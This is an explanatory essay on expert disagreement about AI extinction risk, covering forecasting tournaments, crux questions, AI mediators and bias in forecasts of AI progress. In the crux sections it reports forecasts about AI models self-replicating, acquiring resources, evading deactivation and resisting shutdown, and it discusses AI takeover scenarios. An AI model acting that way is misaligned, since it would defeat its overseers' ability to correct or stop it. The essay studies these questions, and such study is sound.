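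If they agreed about the chance of a "yes", they shouldn't expect the crux to bring them closer together. With a 50 percent chance of "yes", his estimate today would be 3 percent instead of 1, and the gap would be 17 points now and, on average, 17 points once the answer is known. So a pair that wants to settle a disagreement should look for events that one of them expects and the other doesn't. An event that would terrify both of them won't help if they consider it equally unlikely.

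Whether an answer brings them closer also depends on how the gap is measured. Her estimate is 20 times his today and would still be 20 times his after a "no", but only about five and a half times his after a "yes". Measured as a ratio, the gap therefore narrows only after the alarming answer. Percentage points are more natural for someone deciding how much danger to accept, while ratios better show changes in very small estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues scored their cruxes on a logarithmic scale because they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent was often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent.

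### The tournament of 2022

The institute's first exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). Some were experts on particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear war or engineered diseases. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a year or two away. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with incentives to share their best arguments.

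*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters had four months together, and neither side materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. But the two groups often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030.

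Readers of the results doubted the debate had been a fair test. Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months, split with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Others complained that discussion had dwindled, or that too few of the experts knew machine learning.

### The collaboration of 2023

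The organisers designed the second exercise partly to answer these complaints. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 22 people and only one main question. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, to recommend participants.

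The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and could question outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position and propose cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and intervened in the online forum a few times when people became combative.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
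| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but the arguments may have had little to do with it. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. They could have learned this from the news rather than from the conversations. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so that their median rose but their mean fell. There was no comparison group that made the same two estimates without talking, so there is no way to tell how much of the five-point fall came from the conversations.

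Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. The worried participants knew the sceptics thought that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong and that killing everyone would be hard. The sceptics knew the worried group thought that alignment was an unsolved technical problem and that competition would make companies careless.

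The match was incomplete, though. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the worried case left out one of the worried group's arguments, that *survival* also requires many things to go right. This argument is the mirror image of the sceptics' own favourite argument.

### What the best crux achieved

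Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts. They also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions, including fuller versions of promising ten-minute ones.

The question expected to bring the groups closest together resembled the crux in the worked example. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Some version of this question was the best crux on the list for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant.

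The report works through a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Catastrophe today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (worried) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15.0% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |

The two sides are 22.7 points apart. A "yes" on the best question that 22 people found in two months would put them about 30 points apart, and a "no" about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues averaged the odds from the two sides' forecasts of a "yes", which gives 22 percent. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, although weighting the gaps by that 22 percent gives closer to 21.7. On either figure, the question should remove about one point of the disagreement, or roughly 5 percent.

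Nearly all of that comes from Yael, since Blake would hardly react to either answer. The median sceptic would have reacted more, raising their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent after a "yes", but thought a "yes" had only a 1 percent chance.

Several questions that people often argue about turned out to be useless as cruxes. The typical member of either group would not have changed their estimate at all on learning that the American economy had grown by 4 percent a year, that the government had begun to require tests of AI systems before release, or that Democrats and Republicans had split over AI. In some cases the wording may have been the problem. For example, participants thought it mattered whether AI systems develop dangerous subgoals, but published demonstrations of this would not have changed the typical estimate in either group. One participant thought such demonstrations were easy to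 produce, and another objected that the answer would depend on who was judging.

Other answers would widen the disagreement. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. A worried participant called Riley, who put the risk at 30 percent, would drop to 15 percent after a "yes" and rise to about 34 percent after a "no". A sceptic called Claire, who put it at 0.0000001 percent, would not move either way. Riley thought there was a 20 percent chance that the researchers would change their minds, and Claire thought there was a 1 percent chance. If Claire's forecast is right, Riley will almost certainly become more worried, and the gap between them will grow.

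All these numbers date from spring 2023, and the participants may think differently now. The organisers also chose these 22 people for their opposing views, so the results are weak evidence of how a random pair of experts would behave.

### Two readings of a gap that persists

Robert Aumann proved that two rational people must end with the same probability if they update by Bayes' rule, start from identical priors, and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and final probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. So if two people still disagree after a long exchange, either someone is reasoning badly, they started from different priors, or they haven't managed to share what they know and think.

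Among the questions due for an answer by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5 percent, the typical sceptic would move to 1 percent. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the typical worried participant would drop from 25 to 6 percent, while the typical sceptic would not move. This may mean that group loyalty and entrenched leanings kept the groups apart. Rosenberg and colleagues lean towards thinking the responses were sensible, because if the people whose judgment you trust most have all changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something.

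One commenter on the institute's summary thought the worried side had more reason to be biased. The commenter argued that safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2 percent rather than 0.1 percent. This understates superforecasters' reasons for bias. They have a reputation for staying calm when others get carried away, and some may be reluctant to endorse a story about the end of the world.

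The more charitable reading is that the groups hold different general theories, and that nothing likely to happen by 2030 can show which theory is right. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps.

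The METR question shows how little a few years of evidence can do to settle the disagreement. The median worried participant gave a "yes" a 25 percent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent. Suppose these are the predictions of two theories, and an observer thinks each theory equally likely to be right. A "no" has a probability of 99 percent on the sceptics' theory and 75 percent on the worried theory, a likelihood ratio of only 1.32, so it should raise the observer's confidence in the sceptics' theory from 50 to 57 percent. A "yes", which both groups considered unlikely, is 25 times as probable on the worried theory and should raise the observer's confidence in that theory from 50 to 96 percent.

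The participants' longer-range forecasts also favour the charitable reading. The sceptics gave a median 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. People who see a 30 percent chance of disaster are not simply cheerful about AI. Still, forecasters risk nothing by predicting disaster in the distant future, and a hopeful person could comfort herself by moving the danger a few centuries away.

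A second commenter suggested testing for special pleading by checking whether the worried participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only when the conclusion is an AI catastrophe, they are probably protecting the conclusion. The same test applies to the sceptics. Someone who expects slow change in AI should also expect it in, say, genetic engineering or the price of solar power, unless they can explain the difference.

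The participants also left a record that can be tested in 2030. Yael's forecasts imply that a "no" on the METR question should take her from 22.9 to 19.4 percent. If the answer is "no" and she stays at 23 because of an argument she had already heard in 2023, that would suggest a leaning. It would also suggest a leaning if a sceptic who had promised to go to 1 percent after a "yes" then decided that the testers' criteria were too easy. To make such excuses harder, a pair should describe in advance what kind of "yes" they have in mind. Asked whether an AI will "resist being shut down", a worried person may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a program that meets the definition on a technicality.

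People are stubborn in arguments outside AI too. Scientists on opposite sides of a dispute sometimes design a study together to settle it. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of people who had done this said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said that no one's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. These scientists could test their disagreements with experiments, which may be harder to do in debates about AI risk.

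### Why agreement is not enough

These exercises can't be judged by convergence alone, because people can agree and still be wrong. The tournament's two groups often agreed about AI in the short term, but *Assessing near-term accuracy* found that both had underestimated its progress. Discussion may only make people more confident in an error they share.

Two people can also agree out of politeness. Suppose the worried person and the sceptic from the worked example both finish at 10 percent. She asks him to fill in the crux table again. He still thinks a "yes" is 10 percent likely, and that his estimate would be 5.5 percent after a "yes" and 0.5 percent after a "no", which averages to 1 percent when weighted by likelihood. He has changed his answer without changing the beliefs behind it, perhaps because he likes her or is tired of arguing. If he had instead raised his probability of a "yes"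 after she showed him some test results, others could examine the reason for his new estimate.

Two people can honestly move closer to agreement and still be biased. A frightened person and a furious one might both correct their misreading of the same report and move five points closer, yet continue to misread everything else. A structured disagreement can expose errors that the other person can see, but not errors they share, so the choice of partner matters more than the number of hours. A pair also learns more by finding exactly which forecast divides them, even if they still disagree, than by splitting the difference.

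### An AI system as mediator

Human moderators are expensive, and each side may suspect them of favouring the other, so some researchers have turned to AI. In the 2026 podcast study, Koçak and colleagues used language models to find the root disagreements between speakers, many of whom had never debated each other. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute between opposing groups of scientists. An AI mediator would be patient and cheap, but people have to trust it even when they dislike its conclusions.

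Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, tested this kind of trust in three preregistered experiments with 804 people. Participants read about a reliable AI system that had detected an odd pattern in someone's decisions. In one story, a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage requests from same-sex couples. In another, a judge ruled against corporations in pollution cases far more often than average. Whatever they thought of AI in general, participants trusted the system more, thought it fairer and were more willing to act on its finding when the finding fitted their politics.

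These systems were accusing someone, not mediating, and the cases were hypothetical. It is also partly reasonable to doubt a machine that contradicts a well-founded belief, as it was to doubt the unwelcome tables in the self-driving car experiment. But even if the distrust is reasonable, a mediator can't do its job if it loses one side's trust whenever it makes a point for the other.

Warning people that a source is biased can make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment run in December 2025 and January 2026, in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it. Among those given no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing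 party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less. They also wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped listening.

Anyone could write a similar warning for a debate about AI risk. A worried participant might be told that the company that made the mediator earns money by selling AI, and a sceptic might be told that the same company has publicly warned of extinction. Both warnings would be true of several companies, and each side could reasonably take its warning seriously.

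The experiment is also evidence that AI can persuade people despite a warning, because more than two-thirds of the effect remained among people who had read the strongest one. Other studies support this. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that conversations with an AI weakened such beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human, which suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who believed it was human. That was only a correlation, and they may have decided their opponent was an AI because it had persuaded them.

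However, persuasiveness may not be a good quality in a mediator. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists. There is no such consensus on the chance of an AI catastrophe, so if a system had persuaded both sides to accept 8 percent, they would have agreed on a number that nobody had shown to be right.

It is safer to use AI systems for tasks whose results both people can check. An AI system can point out that someone's three crux numbers don't average to her stated estimate, list the premises each side left unstated, or draft a summary of the sceptic's case for the sceptic to correct. If he distrusts the draft, he can rewrite it, and the worried person then has his argument in his own words.

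## Scoring forecasts for errors that lean one way

Once the dates of a person's forecasts have passed, anyone can compare them with what happened, without relying on her ability to examine her own thoughts. If she simply knows little about AI, she should overestimate progress about as often as she underestimates it, but if she has a steady bias, most of her errors should go the same way. Most groups with a public record expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, although a well-known scenario of very fast progress overestimated how far AI would get in 2025. It is much harder to show that hope or dread caused these errors.

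### Two scores for the same forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The outcome $o$ counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Squaring makes every error positive, so the Brier score shows how large the errors were but not which way they went. The mean signed error leaves out the squaring:

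$$\text{Mean signed error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for four AI capability milestones, and the first three occur.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | −0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 20% | 1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| C | 30% | 1 | −0.7 | 0.49 |
| D | 20% | 0 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| Average | 20% | 0.75 | −0.55 | 0.495 |

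His Brier score of 0.495 is about twice as bad as if he had said 50 percent every time. His mean signed error of −0.55 means his forecasts were, on average, 55 percentage points too low. A second forecaster who gave the same milestones 90, 90, 30 and 90 percent would have a Brier score of 0.33, which is also poor, but a mean signed error of zero. She was careless or unlucky, but her overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

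We cannot infer the first forecaster's mood from the −0.55 alone, because expecting slow progress would have been comforting if he is afraid of AI but disappointing if he owns shares in an AI company.

If the milestones are independent and his probabilities were right, three or more of the four would occur only about 2.4 percent of the time. But one advance, such as a better way of training models to reason, might cause all of them. Suppose that whenever one milestone occurs, so does every other that he thought at least as likely. Three or more would then occur 20 percent of the time, and his record would be only mildly surprising. In that case he missed one advance, and he should count the three failures as little more than one.

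### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Four of the questions were about AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
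| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A low probability for the actual result shows that a forecast missed, but not in which direction. Here all four misses were in the same direction. The models scored higher than forecasters expected on the three tests, and the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'. However, all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the misses are far from independent.

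The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. So general pessimism about technology can't explain why they underestimated AI. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps superforecasters habitually expect little change, and specialists expect a lot of progress in their own field.

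The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But it keeps any error that most of the forecasts share, so a researcher looking for a group's leaning should check the median.

A later panel also underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent after the survey closed, years earlier than predicted. Later sets of test problems may be harder, but the final answer to the panel's question can't be lower than 33 percent.

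*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' predictions over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. He found the leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic, but anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have done well. These leaders were closer than most, even though they have a commercial reason to make exciting predictions. Todd himself had also expected progress to be too slow in a March 2025 article, which many readers accused of repeating the companies' hype.

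These records cover overlapping years and the same technology. They agree partly because the same advances surprised everyone, so they are weaker evidence about anyone's temperament than the same number of independent records would be.

### A group that was already worried

If dread makes people exaggerate, it should show in the forecasts of people who fear AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 of them, or nearly so. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half expected such machines by 2030. Here are their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

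| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
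| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two forecasts were too high, three were clearly too low and two were almost exact. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30 percent too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model and about 10 percent too high afterwards, so the direction of an error can depend on when people answer.

The group also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. One person making these forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.26 and a mean signed error of −0.48.

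People this worried would presumably dislike higher danger ratings and welcome more public concern about AI. They underestimated the danger ratings and overestimated the public concern, as one would expect if hope had swayed their forecasts. But this is only a handful of questions, and some participants gave reasons that suggest another explanation. They thought companies would avoid reporting dangerous abilities because such reports attract scrutiny, and they doubted that models could give much help to amateurs trying to make weapons. These beliefs about companies and models could be wrong whatever a person's mood.

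Participants who expected the all-capable machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected the machines later. The second group's benchmark forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87 percent of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58 percent did. Ranges that miss on both sides are too narrow. If nearly all the misses fall on the same side, the forecasts also lean one way.

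### A scenario that ran ahead of events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The organisation's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change predicted for eight months after publication would take just over twelve months.

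The predictions missed in both directions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent.

The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are combined, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging within each category first gave results from 58 to 66 percent, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The graders preferred the first method, although it was less flattering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so faster progress may not explain all of the increase.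 Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey they had chosen to measure it. The 421 forecasters had also overestimated public attention.

By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of an effect that large below 4 percent.

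METR's figure is an estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Other data suggest the scenario is still too fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the real research tasks AI can complete are much shorter than "AI 2027" and extrapolations of METR's tests imply, and that the gap is widening. Someone who chose between these measures after seeing both could report an error in whichever direction she liked.

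A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster updates too little each time. The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A small change followed in August and a large one in November. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained in November that many people's new forecasts looked like corrections of an earlier failure to update. Three revisions are too few to show that the AI Futures forecasters update too little, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four.

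### A wrong model without a mood

In her 2020 report "Biological Anchors", the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to build AI with human-level abilities. Her estimate centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of her disputed assumptions proved right but that her date was about twenty years too late.

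According to the explanation quoted in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make computing power 30 percent more effective each year, but the true figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, computing power becomes about 3.7 times as effective at the first rate and 243 times as effective at the second. She had relied mainly on one paper about an easy task where researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

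Anyone could make that mistake, whatever they felt about AI. Bias may still have contributed, because Cotra rounded the number down where others might have rounded it up, and several smaller errors were in the same direction. But she came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, so her 2020 error was apparently not a lasting habit.

To tell whether a bad model or a mood caused her errors, a forecaster can replace the faulty number and recalculate. If the other forecasts that used the number then come out about right, the model caused the error. If her forecasts were also too slow on questions that never depended on the number, a general leaning becomes more likely.

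Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in August that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had already seen the output of one simplified model. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when three methods gave nearly the same date for automated programming, but he had guessed the inputs for all three. A leaning towards early dates would affect every guess, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if three people working independently had each used one method.

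### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The tournament participants who forecast AI best in the short run did not agree about the long run, so their accuracy is no guide to which P(doom) others should adopt. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant.

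This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because the scores of the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen. Most of the questions were also about subjects other than AI, so someone excellent at forecasting AI could get an ordinary score by misjudging, for example, the price of hydrogen.

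Someone could forecast AI capabilities perfectly and still be wrong about whether they lead to catastrophe. Two people might both correctly predict that a model will pass a difficult hacking test, but one expects companies to repair their systems before criminals can use such a model, and the other expects them to be too late. They would get the same score even if their estimates of the danger were far apart. According to another comment on the AI Futures Project's grading, the project's forecasts of benchmarks and revenue are easy to check, but nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

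Poor forecasts should still count against the premises behind them. Suppose one sceptic puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.1 percent because he expects AI to improve slowly. AI has improved quickly since 2022, so he should reconsider his estimate. Another sceptic gives the same 0.1 percent because she thinks killing every human would be extremely hard, even for a superintelligent system. AI's higher scores on mathematics tests give her much less reason to change her estimate.

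More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts a 9 percent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Keeping a personal record

A reader can test her own forecasts for a leaning as follows:

1. Choose questions that will have clear answers within a year or two, and name the source that will settle each one. Include questions about security incidents, repairs and laws as well as capabilities.
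2. Before giving a probability, mark each outcome as welcome, unwelcome or neutral.
3. Write down the main reason for the forecast, and mark any questions that share a cause.
4. Keep every question in the record, even if it later seems badly chosen.
5. When the answers arrive, calculate the mean signed error separately for welcome and unwelcome outcomes. Average the errors within each set of questions that share a cause, and count the set once.

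She should also decide in advance what evidence would make her change a grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, states what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. It rates three of the major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

The last step of the procedure matters because errors on welcome and unwelcome outcomes can cancel. Suppose a reader has recorded 20 independent forecasts:

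| Outcomes | Average forecast | Share that happened | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 welcome | 60% | 40% | +0.20 |
| 10 unwelcome | 25% | 40% | −0.15 |
| All 20 | 42.5% | 40% | +0.025 |

She expected too much good news and too little bad, so her errors nearly cancel and she looks almost unbiased overall. A fearful forecaster would expect too much bad news and too little good. Someone who merely expects too much to happen would have positive errors on both good and bad outcomes.

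Her gap of 0.35 between the two kinds could still be luck. If all her probabilities had been right, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in eleven. With 50 forecasts of each kind, a gap of 0.35 would be very unlikely to be luck, but a gap of 0.10 would still be weak evidence of a lean.

If the gap persists, she should recheck her reassuring evidence, starting with the reasons she also gave for the forecasts that failed. She shouldn't just add 0.35 to her P(doom), because her record doesn't show that she is wrong by the same amount about extinction as about next year's security incidents.
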